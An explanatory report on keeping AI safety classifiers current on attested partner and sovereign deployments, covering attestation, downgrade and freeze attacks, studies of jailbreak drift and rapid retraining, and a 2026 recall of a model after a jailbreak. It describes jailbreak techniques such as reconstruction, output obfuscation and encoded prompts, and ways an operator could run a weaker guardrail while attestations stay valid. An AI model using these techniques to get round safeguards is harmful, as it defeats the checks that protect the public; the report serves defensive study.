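# Keeping safety classifiers current on attested partner and sovereign AI deployments

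## Safety classifiers, attestation and why an update breaks the match

A safety classifier is a model or filter that checks the inputs or outputs of a larger AI model and blocks dangerous content, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Developers add classifiers because training a model to refuse such requests doesn't always work. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across most questions in a domain. When a developer learns of a jailbreak, it can retrain or adjust its classifier and release a new version, which it can install on its own servers at any time.

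Many models also run on hardware the developer does not control, in another company's cloud or a government's data centre. Attestation offers some assurance there. The hardware produces signed evidence of which software it has loaded, and an outside party checks that evidence before trusting the machine with anything valuable. The simplest check requires an exact match with one approved build. This catches tampering, but it also rejects every improvement to the classifier until someone approves the new build. Meanwhile, the old classifier stays in service with a known weakness.

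### What an update changes

A typical setup places one classifier on each side of the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) pairs an input classifier, which reads the user's prompt, with an output classifier, which reads the reply as the model produces it. The output classifier stops many known tricks, including many-shot jailbreaking, where the attacker fills the prompt with many invented examples of the model complying. The input classifier is there partly to catch prompts that ask for the answer in a disguised form, which the output classifier might miss.

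The team trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written constitution that sets out which kinds of content are harmful and which are acceptable. To cover a new threat, they can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain. The successor described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has more parts: exchange classifiers, which assess a prompt and its reply together; two-stage classifiers, in which a lightweight check passes suspicious traffic to a stronger one; and probes, small detectors that monitor the main model's internal activity.

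An update may retrain the classifier, which changes its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Sometimes the developer leaves the weights alone and moves the threshold, the risk score above which the system blocks. An edit to the policy text takes effect directly if the classifier reads its policy at run time; otherwise it may require new weights. Engineers also change the surrounding code to fix a bug or close a path by which text could skip the check. A safeguard build is one released version, with a specific set of weights, threshold, policy text and code. A new build has the same effect on attestation whether it contains a complete retraining or one altered digit.

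### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or change. To attest what is in it, the platform loads the software and computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash that changes if any byte of the software or its settings changes. The hardware signs the measurement with a key whose certificate leads back to the chip maker or cloud provider. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with its reference values, the measurements it approved in advance. Another party then acts on the result, for instance by sending confidential data or the key that decrypts a model's weights.

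The usual names for the parties come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2023 as RFC 9334. The machine being checked, the Attester, sends Evidence to the Verifier. The Verifier appraises the Evidence and issues an Attestation Result, which the Relying Party uses to decide whether to grant access. An Endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware's ability to measure and sign. Three other roles matter most when software changes. A Reference Value Provider supplies the approved measurements, a Verifier Owner sets the policy for using them, and a Relying Party Owner sets the policy for which results to accept. One organisation can hold several of these roles, but a new build often has to satisfy two policies set by different organisations.

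Birkholz and colleagues list three ways an attestation attempt can fail: the Evidence does not satisfy the Verifier, the result does not satisfy the Relying Party, or the Verifier is out of reach. The Verifier is routinely out of reach at a site with no outside connection. They also describe two routes for the messages. In the passport model, the Attester gets its result from the Verifier and presents it wherever it needs access. In the background-check model, the Relying Party forwards the Evidence to the Verifier. The passport model suits a site with a poor connection, but an approval can remain in use after the policy changes if the Relying Party accepts old results.

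A measurement rarely covers a single file. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* gives the rule by which one measurement register (MR) accumulates a whole boot sequence:

`MR_new = hash(MR_old ∥ hash(measured data))`

The symbol ∥ joins two strings end to end. Each component is combined with the result of those before it, so the final value depends on every component and the order in which they load. This makes the value hard to imitate. Google Cloud acknowledges that it also means a small software update changes the value, and that policies tied to specific values are a burden to maintain. It advises using the more stable registers, but this helps little when the component to be checked changes often.

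Exact matching is a policy choice, though. RFC 9334 also allows a Verifier to test whether a value belongs to an approved set or falls within a range. AWS's guide to Nitro Enclaves, *Cryptographic attestation*, describes separate registers for hashes of the whole image file (PCR0), the application (PCR2) and the certificate that signed the image (PCR8). A policy based on PCR8 keeps working when the image changes, but it also accepts every older image signed with the same certificate, including those with known faults. Some systems therefore add a minimum version number. *TrustMee* (2026) describes a similar option in Google's Confidential Space, where the verifier doesn't have to approve a new hash at every release. The paper also describes a related scheme with signed reference values, in which the verifier must still decide who may sign and keep track of revocations.

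A match identifies the software but does not show that the software is good. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) says that for attested routers handling AI traffic, a measurement indicates known-good code only when it can be traced to audited source. In practice, this requires reproducible builds, where anyone who compiles the published source gets an identical file and therefore an identical hash. Without them, according to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a user learns that the machine runs some fixed software but not which software. A match also does not rule out later changes, because *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) defines measurements as digests of the initial software and configuration. *Double Blind Evals* warns that if the TEE leaves a remote login open, an administrator can change the code after the signed hash has been sent.

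### A guardrail inside the measured program

In March 2026, Jin, Duan and colleagues from Sahara AI and the University of Southern California applied attestation directly to a safety filter in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They wanted to prevent false advertising. A company that runs an AI agent (a model that plans and uses tools) can announce that a guardrail checks every answer and then switch the guardrail off. Users cannot tell, and the company will not open its system for inspection because its prompts are trade secrets.

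Their solution is an open-source wrapper that contains the guardrail and its configuration. The wrapper loads into a TEE, and the hardware measures it. The company then passes in its private agent, which the measurement does not cover. The agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls all go through the wrapper. For each response, the TEE signs a document whose main contents are the wrapper's measurement m and a commitment d = Hash(x, r), where x is the user's input and r is the response. A user who checks both knows that this response to this input came out of that wrapper.

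The team built the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AWS Nitro Enclaves, and then tested it against tampering. They altered a line of guardrail code in ten trials, and the measurement failed to match in all ten. Verification also detected all hundred corrupted attestation documents and all hundred altered responses. Running inside the enclave (AWS's word for its TEE) slowed the guardrails and the agent's responses by 25 to 38 percent. Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier from Meta, took 547 milliseconds on average inside the enclave and 421 outside. Producing the attestation added about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a typical ordinary machine for the agent, mainly because the whole guardrail runtime must be held in memory.

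Jin and colleagues stress that none of this proves safety. In their test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 percent of the unsafe examples. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest company can study it and design an agent that evades it while every attestation remains valid. A bug in the wrapper might also let the agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail.

Another gap is that the experiments called Llama Guard through an outside service, OpenRouter, so the measurement covered the code that made the call but not the classifier's weights. If the service had replaced the weights with better or worse ones, m would have stayed the same. Jin and colleagues let the verifier decide whether to trust such services.

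If a classifier's weights are inside the measured image, each retraining changes the measurement. Moving them outside lets the operator update them freely, but the attestation then no longer identifies the classifier. In *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design study on protecting model weights and user data, Pattern Labs and Anthropic keep the main model's weights out of the enclave image. The image instead contains a generic loader, which they say "might not require frequent changes". That is reasonable for a loader but much less so for a program with a built-in safety classifier. A compromise is to hash the changeable parts separately and put those hashes in the signed evidence. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, do something close to this with a prototype test environment for regulators, which attests a new policy manifest for every prompt and binds in a hash of the model's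 weights. The policy can then change without a rebuild, but somebody still has to decide which hashes of the weights are acceptable.

### One changed setting

Suppose a guardrail of this kind blocks any reply with a risk score above 0.8. Its maintainers learn of a jailbreak that produces dangerous replies scoring 0.75, so they edit one line of the configuration to lower the threshold to 0.7, then rebuild.

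Sahara AI's project page, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, lists the steps for checking an answer. The user requests the attestation document and checks its signature, which is valid because the hardware is genuine. The user then compares PCR2 with the expected value, and the two differ. Finally, the user hashes the response, and the hash matches. So a real enclave produced this exact response, but it ran a program other than the approved one. The user would get the same results if the company had deleted the guardrail. In the simulated attacks, a modified guardrail produced the same mismatch in the measurement m.

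To fix the mismatch, the user needs a new expected value, either from the publisher or by rebuilding the program from source. Until then, a strict verifier rejects the safer build and keeps accepting the weaker one, whose measurement it still stores. The project's own documents contain an example of such a mismatch. A sample conversation in the paper has a PCR2 value beginning 5760ec, while the expected value on the project page begins 998908, most likely because the team rebuilt the program in between. It is impossible to tell from the two strings which build is newer or better.

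A mismatch serves as a warning to a person reading a chat. If the Relying Party is instead a service that holds the decryption key for a model's weights, the updated machine doesn't get the key and the model does not start.

### Who controls the site and who wants what

A partner deployment is a developer's model served from another company's cloud or data centre. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 reports that Anthropic had partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft by November 2025. elsiejang1 also describes a US policy of exporting chips, data centres and models together to allied countries, where local staff or state actors may be a threat. A sovereign deployment runs on infrastructure that a government controls or keeps under its jurisdiction. Some of these sites are air-gapped (cut off from outside networks). In *Securing Intelligence*, a report for MIT Lincoln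 Laboratory, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for air-gapped systems because of concerns over data sovereignty, security and privacy. Google offers its Gemini models for such sites, according to BriefGlance's *Google's Gemini AI Comes On-Premises in High-Security Partnership*.

| Deployment | Who controls the hardware | Who can run the verifier | Network link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | The partner company | Developer, partner or an outside service | Normally open; the partner can restrict it |
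| Sovereign, connected | A government, or a company under its jurisdiction | Open to negotiation | The government can filter or close it |
| Sovereign, disconnected | Usually the government | Somebody inside the site | None; people carry updates in |

The problem could arise in these places, but they are not examples of attested classifiers in service. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes technology that Anthropic is "researching and building". The AWS attestation guide for its European Sovereign Cloud documents the mechanism, not any developer's use of it.

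The developer wants a fix installed everywhere quickly, because someone trying to misuse the model needs only one site that lacks it. The operator is responsible for uptime and wants control over what runs on its machines. It has some reason to be cautious. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the model owner builds the enclave program, the other parties cannot be sure that the owner has not added a way to reveal their data. The two companies recommend source code that every party can audit and an independent check that the binary matches it. The audit and the check have to be repeated for each release. The customer wants to know what is running, and presumably does not want a filter that suddenly starts refusing legitimate work.

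Misusers benefit from outdated filters and from knowing which sites run them. Birkholz and colleagues caution that evidence of weak firmware helps attackers choose targets. The same reasoning suggests that sites should be careful about who sees their classifier attestations, because a public record of builds would let attackers find the sites where last month's jailbreak still works.

### Four ways to fall behind

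Exposure time runs from when a jailbreak becomes usable until the last affected site runs a build that stops it. Slow approval, refusal, downgrade and freeze can each lengthen it. They need different remedies, but an outside observer may see the same thing in each case, a valid signature over an old measurement.

With slow approval, everyone intends to install the new build, but testing, audit and the distribution of new reference values take time. Better preparation shortens the delay, as does an overlap window, during which the verifier accepts both the old and new builds so that sites don't all have to switch at once.

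An operator that refuses an update knows about it and chooses not to install it, perhaps because it distrusts the developer or objects to what the new filter blocks. Attestation can reveal a refusal but cannot reverse it. A lease, meaning a permission or key that lapses unless somebody renews it, limits how long the operator can keep running without the update. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for building rules into AI chips, explains that a device that needs a new licence every three months can ignore an update for that long. The drawback is that the service stops when the lease runs out.

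In a downgrade attack, an attacker makes a system run an older, weaker version of its software that is still genuine and signed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a variant they call "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave", in which the attacker starts a retired enclave program that has a known flaw but is still permitted to obtain the decryption key. They are concerned with the theft of model weights. With classifiers, the same failure to withdraw permission would let an operator go back to a version that the developer had already replaced. The remedy is revocation, which means withdrawing approval from a build that the verifier once accepted.

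A freeze attack hides newer versions from a site, so the site stays on its current build and nobody there sees a reason to object. Fresh evidence does not prevent this. A verifier can check that evidence is recent by sending a nonce, an unpredictable number for the Attester to sign, but the verifier's own list of reference values may be months old. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) therefore counts the freshness of that list among the factors that determine how strong the evidence is. A disconnected site has much the same problem even without an attacker, because its staff cannot tell whether there is no update or it just hasn't arrived. The software inside the TEE cannot always work out how old it is either, because many TEEs have no trustworthy clock, as Birkholz and colleagues note.

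## How fast classifiers go out of date and how fast they can be replaced

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) gives figures for how long it takes to repair a classifier after someone finds a jailbreak. The report covers the protections for models that might help a person with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one to two hours. Getting it into production sometimes took days longer, even on the developer's own servers.

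Anthropic tested whether such a repair works using about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It split the prompts by date, trained a classifier on variations generated from the older half and tested it on the newer half. The attack success rate fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Splitting by date made the test fairer than a random split, which would have put near-copies of the same attack in both halves. But all the prompts came from one red-teaming programme, so the newer attacks probably resembled the older ones more than next year's attacks will.

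The repair also made the classifier block more harmless requests. On GPQA-bio, a set of graduate-level biology questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9 percent to 21.5 percent.

Anthropic said it could often adjust a classifier in 1 to 10 days, but that building a new kind of defence would take weeks to months. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on one day out of every five to ten, or less. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic looked back at this forecast and said it knew of no public universal jailbreak in the previous six months or more. However, the ones it learned of privately, through its bug bounty and outside testers, "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", and the latest repair was still under way.

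### Training on variations of an attack

The method behind the 2025 test comes from Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*. They argued that since nobody has built a model that resists every jailbreak, developers should also watch for new ones and block them quickly. Their technique, jailbreak proliferation, starts with a single successful attack. A language model summarises how the attack works, then writes a similar prompt for a different harmful request. They generated 1,000 such attempts for each of six attack strategies and used them, along with harmless queries, to update the defence.

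They compared five ways of using the new examples: writing text-matching rules, adding a protective suffix to each user's prompt, showing the classifier the most similar known attacks before it judged a new prompt, training a small statistical model, and fine-tuning the classifier, which means training it further on the new data. Fine-tuning worked best. With one observed example per strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6 percent on average, and of unfamiliar variants by 93.6 percent. The variants differed substantially from the attacks used in training. For example, one strategy hid requests in a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes during training and in Morse code during the test. Text-matching rules did nearly as well on familiar attacks but much worse on variants.

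The most effective repair therefore changes the classifier's weights, but some defences can be updated without changing any weights. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that relies on stored collections of known attacks and refreshes them automatically, for example weekly or monthly. A site that left these collections out of the measurement would need another way to control what goes into them, particularly because the system chooses outside datasets partly by popularity and without human review.

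Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer can spot a successful jailbreak afterward by examining the model's answers, so their results are little help in estimating how long it takes to notice one.

### Slow drift and sudden novelty

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how a detector's miss rate changes when nobody updates it. The study used 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. Many of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users posted and voted on them. The study used the votes to estimate which jailbreaks people would have tried on a given day. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5 percent nine months later.

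They then retrained the detector every week, treating the current version's labels for that week's prompts as correct. With the threshold set to flag one harmless query in a thousand, the fixed detector missed about 4 percent of jailbreaks over the period. The self-trained one missed 0.3 percent, the same as a detector retrained on human labels. In the last month of data, monthly retraining did as well as weekly. A site that approves a new build once a month could probably keep up with drift this slow.

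But the approach needs enough human labels at the start. With human labels for only the first week and monthly retraining, the detector caught 95.6 percent of jailbreaks at a slightly looser threshold, barely more than the 95.5 percent it caught without retraining.

The self-trained detector also performs poorly on entirely new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested it on two automated methods that were absent from their data, GCG and AutoDAN, which use a computer search to find text that defeats a model's safeguards. Among prompts that drew a harmful answer, the detector caught 14 percent of the GCG attacks and 10 percent of the AutoDAN ones. A separate monitor swaps other harmful requests into a suspicious prompt and checks whether the model answers those too. It caught 79 percent of the GCG attacks and 51 percent of the AutoDAN ones. The monitor is too slow and error-prone to block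 traffic directly, but it could alert staff to new kinds of attack.

The 2023 data may also understate current drift. People wrote those jailbreaks by hand, and the study assumed they were not trying to evade the detector. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to handle novelty automatically. They began by disguising harmful prompts in three ways and showing them to Llama Guard, the Meta classifier. It caught 72 percent of the plain prompts, but only 50 percent of those rewritten with a role-play template, 20 percent of those hidden in code and 12 percent of those in Base64, a standard text encoding. Their own guardrail treats unusual inputs as possible attacks. It turns each prompt x into a list of numbers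 f(x) and computes the distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in its training data:

`d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]`

Here μ_c is the average for class c, safe or unsafe, and Σ describes how the training data vary. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, the system learns from the prompt using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

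Across ten kinds of attack, the guardrail needed a median of two updates, each on a single prompt, to reach its best performance. Prompts encoded in Base64 or translated into Zulu took longer. LoRA also kept the classifier's F1 score on ordinary prompts at about 85 percent, compared with 80 percent when the team retrained all the weights. F1 penalises both missed threats and wrongly blocked requests. The updates used only real jailbreaks, however, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when unusual but innocent requests also trigger updates.

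An attested site could hardly approve each version of a classifier like this, since its weights might change several times an hour. The verifier would have to approve the updating procedure instead and trust the versions it produces.

### A guardrail that updates itself in production

Among published accounts, Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has gone furthest in putting these ideas into practice. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how the company has updated its commercial guardrail since April 2026. For comparison, they also tested AdaptiveGuard, which never adapted to misinformation about territorial sovereignty because the misinformation looked like ordinary text and the detector never flagged it.

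Sangfor's process starts when its internal security team confirms a new threat and supplies at least 30 examples. Some reports come from customers, red-team exercises and security forums. The system also searches live traffic for conversations unusually far from the training data, groups similar ones and passes any group of 30 or more to the team. Requiring a person to confirm each threat slows the process, but Ming and colleagues keep this step because it makes the training data harder to poison.

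Software then writes about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half benign. It checks each example's format and label, and whether the batch covers the threat properly. The current guardrail classifies each example that passes eight times. The system keeps every example with wrong or uncertain results, plus some of the easy ones, and trains a new model on these and the data kept from earlier rounds. Every round starts from the same base model, so the team can discard a bad update without leaving traces of it in later versions.

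The new model can be released only if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and its score on any earlier threat falls by no more than 5 points. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system goes back to writing more data. Results in between lead to a corrective round of training, and after two failures a person takes over.

A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor needed to cover 15 new threats, and the system handled 14 by itself. The exception was an attack in a language with little available training data. Ming and colleagues report that engineering effort no longer limits the pace, which now depends on how quickly threats appear and how long release review takes.

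The gains on new threats were large. F1 on territorial misinformation rose from 21.56 to 98.98 after the relevant update. Some other scores fell. After the gambling update, the system's score on OpenAI's public moderation benchmark dropped from 77.75 to 73.76, then recovered to 76.76 two rounds later. On a reproduced attack that rewrites requests in classical Chinese, the score fell from 97.33 to 93.05 over two rounds. The five-point limit did not apply to these tests, but both drops were within it.

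*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes a way to avoid such side effects. The developer trains a separate small classifier for each new threat, freezes the existing ones and changes only the router that assigns inputs to classifiers. In an attested deployment, this might also make each release easier to approve, because most of the measured components would stay the same.

### When retraining is not enough

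Some jailbreaks exploit the design of the whole system, and training on more examples won't stop them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two such weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier pair of classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless-looking document, such as a set of functions in a codebase, and asks the model to reassemble the question and answer it. In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its reply, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". A classifier that sees only the reply may be unable to identify what the disguised terms refer to.

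These tricks usually make the model less capable, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 percent on a set of hard science questions without disguise, 32.3 percent under one attack and 49 percent under another. The team worried that attackers would find versions that reduce capability even less.

The remedy was the exchange classifier, which evaluates the prompt and reply together. The team reused the existing input classifier without special training, mainly changing when the system called it and what text it received. This change made the safeguards about 50 percent more expensive to run. Two later redesigns reduced the cost. The two-stage version sends only about a tenth of the traffic to its stronger classifier. The final version uses a probe as the first stage and, for suspicious exchanges, combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

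| System | Running cost (original = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and reply together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

In about 1,700 hours, red-teamers found only one serious weakness in the final system, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Nobody found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight.

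Changes like these are harder to deliver to somebody else's hardware than a new set of weights. A site with fixed capacity may not have room for a filter that needs 50% more compute. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so the site has to install matching versions of both. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that even small model updates can silently break classifiers that depend on the model's internal representations, and it recommends retraining the classifier after every update. If an operator approves a new model but delays the new probe, the filter could keep running normally but catch very little.

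Testing takes longer too. The final system ran in shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, processing real traffic so the team could measure its behaviour before relying on it. Anthropic also generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before deploying significant changes.

### Adding up the exposure time

If the steps of a repair follow one another, exposure time is a simple sum:

`exposure time = detection + retraining + testing + approval + rollout + shutdown of old copies`

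Some steps can overlap, which makes the total time shorter than the sum of the steps. For example, an operator might start its own tests before the developer has finished.

Detection is the hardest part to estimate. Anthropic relies on its bug bounty, which averages more than 100 active participants a month, and on contractors who search online forums and black markets. It has given less priority to reviewing past conversations with slower, more powerful classifiers because this produced too little it could act on. Automatic monitoring may help. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks changes in a classifier's scores. It detected the arrival of real jailbreak text in 17 of 20 test runs, but the tests introduced the jailbreaks at a chosen moment and did not follow a natural change over time.

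Simple oversights can last much longer than any of this. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time. With no classifiers running, users needed no jailbreak, and faster retraining would have made no difference.

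Retraining takes between half an hour and a day in the published examples, and testing takes from an hour to a month. Approval adds no time if the developer runs its own servers and signs off on its own releases. At a partner or sovereign site, approval could be the longest step, but none of these studies measured it.

Rollout includes confirming that every site has the new classifier. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to its own service and to its models on AWS and Google Cloud, and checks that each blocks the same content. This tests the classifier's behaviour directly, whereas attestation identifies the software. Some sites do not have these classifiers at all. Claude Gov, the version Anthropic offers on AWS's Secret and Top Secret networks for people with US security clearances, does not require them.

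An attacker can still use the jailbreak on any machine that keeps running the old build, or that can still obtain keys with it during an overlap window.

Slow approval can greatly increase the time a site is exposed to new jailbreaks. Suppose, for illustration, that a new jailbreak appears every 30 days and the developer needs 3 days to detect it, repair the classifier and install the fix. A site that takes the update at once is exposed for 3 days in every 30, or 10 percent of the time. If the operator needs another 21 days to approve each build, the site is exposed for 24 days in every 30, or 80 percent of the time. Saving 40 minutes of training would shorten those 24 days by about 0.1 percent.

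The calculation assumes that jailbreaks arrive at regular intervals, that each works at the site from its first day and that each fix stops its jailbreak completely. It also assumes that the operator can review several builds at once. Anthropic's forecast of one day in every five to ten is equivalent to 3 to 6 days a month, so the 3-day case is at the low end of that range and the 24-day case is far above it.

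Real jailbreaks don't arrive on a timetable. Some appear close together, and then their periods of exposure overlap. If they arrive at random, with an average interval T and an exposure time E for each, the share of time with at least one working jailbreak is:

`share exposed = 1 − e^(−E/T)`

| Illustrative case | E | T | Exposed, regular arrivals | Exposed, random arrivals | Average number of working jailbreaks |
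|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval delay | 3 days | 30 days | 10% | 10% | 0.1 |
| 2-day approval | 5 days | 30 days | 17% | 15% | 0.17 |
| 21-day approval | 24 days | 30 days | 80% | 55% | 0.8 |
| 21-day approval, twice as many jailbreaks | 24 days | 15 days | 100% | 80% | 1.6 |

Overlap lowers the percentage in the third row from 80 to 55, but the average number of working jailbreaks stays the same, and an attacker can choose between several on more days. If jailbreaks arrive at regular intervals and exposure to each lasts longer than that interval, the site is never fully protected.

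Delays get longer when fixes have to queue. If jailbreaks arrive every 15 days and the operator spends 21 days on each fix before starting the next, it will receive about 24 fixes in a year and approve about 17, and the backlog will keep growing. Combining several fixes in one build would prevent this. One fix may also stop several attacks, since Anthropic reports that many of the jailbreaks it has seen exploit overlapping weaknesses.

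Sangfor's experience suggests that new threats can arrive far more often than once a month. It listed fifteen in about two months, or roughly one every four days. At that rate, a guardrail with a 21-day approval delay would have several known gaps at any time. But Sangfor's list includes gambling and misinformation as well as jailbreaks, so it is a poor guide to how often somebody finds a universal jailbreak for weapons questions.

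### Why an operator might test an update or undo it

These figures are a strong argument for quick approval, but an operator has good reason to check builds before installing them. After the repair in Anthropic's 2025 test, the classifier blocked 3.6 more out of every 100 harmless biology questions, one fifth more than before. A hospital, a vaccine laboratory or a public health agency might notice that increase the same day, though most users of a general chatbot would never notice it.

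Developers usually set thresholds using broad samples of conversation, which contain few specialist questions. Peng and colleagues measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of ordinary user queries, and found only a small increase after fine-tuning. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even though all were set to the same refusal rate on WildChat. An operator with unusual traffic therefore learns things from its own tests that the developer's average doesn't show. At a disconnected site, the operator may be the only one who can run those tests. Developers sometimes accept more false positives on purpose, as Anthropic did when it tuned the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to be cautious.

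An update can also reduce false positives. Sangfor's guardrail blocked 67 percent of the benign prompts in the role-play test before it was updated to cover role-play jailbreaks, and under 2 percent afterwards. An operator that delays every release would have kept the older filter, which let through more attacks and refused more legitimate work.

The case for undoing an update is weaker but still real. If a new build stops a laboratory from working, the quickest remedy is to return to the old one. This restores the old false-positive rate but also makes the jailbreak possible again. The verifier must also still accept the old build, which is what a downgrade attack requires. Issuing a third build that keeps the fix and blocks fewer harmless requests is safer. Anthropic thought it could probably do this by training on more examples of advanced but harmless biology. At an attested site, that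 build would need its own approval.

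## The June 2026 recall of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a US government order forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest model, Claude Fable 5, from every customer three days after releasing it. Anthropic then trained a stronger classifier and waited for the government to lift the order. It could shut off access within hours because it served the model itself and through large commercial clouds.

### From release to withdrawal

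Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers to detect dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was available the same day through Anthropic's service, AWS, Microsoft Foundry and others.

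Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which led to a directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

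Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

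### Whether a narrow jailbreak justified the order

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. Anthropic had seen a demonstration, which turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public and that other available models could find without a jailbreak.

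Over the next two weeks Anthropic tested this claim on more models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model.

The company also objected to the standard the order implied. Before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Narrow jailbreaks, however, exist for every safeguard in the industry. Anthropic argued that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company said it wanted governments to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

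The government explained itself much less. *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks* (Park, 2026), citing Wired, says officials told Anthropic they would not approve Fable's release until the company made it impossible to jailbreak. Security experts said this was beyond current technology. After the government lifted the controls, Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That statement doesn't explain why the original finding was serious enough for a recall.

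A stronger case for the order rests on Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 as a model that finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so bypassing them could in principle expose the same abilities. Three days after launch, officials had one example of a bypass and couldn't be sure it worked only on minor flaws. A short suspension would have given them time to find out.

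This argument supports a pause for testing, but it doesn't explain why the order singled out foreign nationals, since an American criminal could have used the same technique. It also weakens once testing shows the jailbreak is narrow. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the government's own testers had little objection to the original classifier.

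*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, provides some independent evidence about the safeguards after the repair. It estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. FAR.AI published these results on 29 July, so they can't settle how strong Fable 5's first classifier was.

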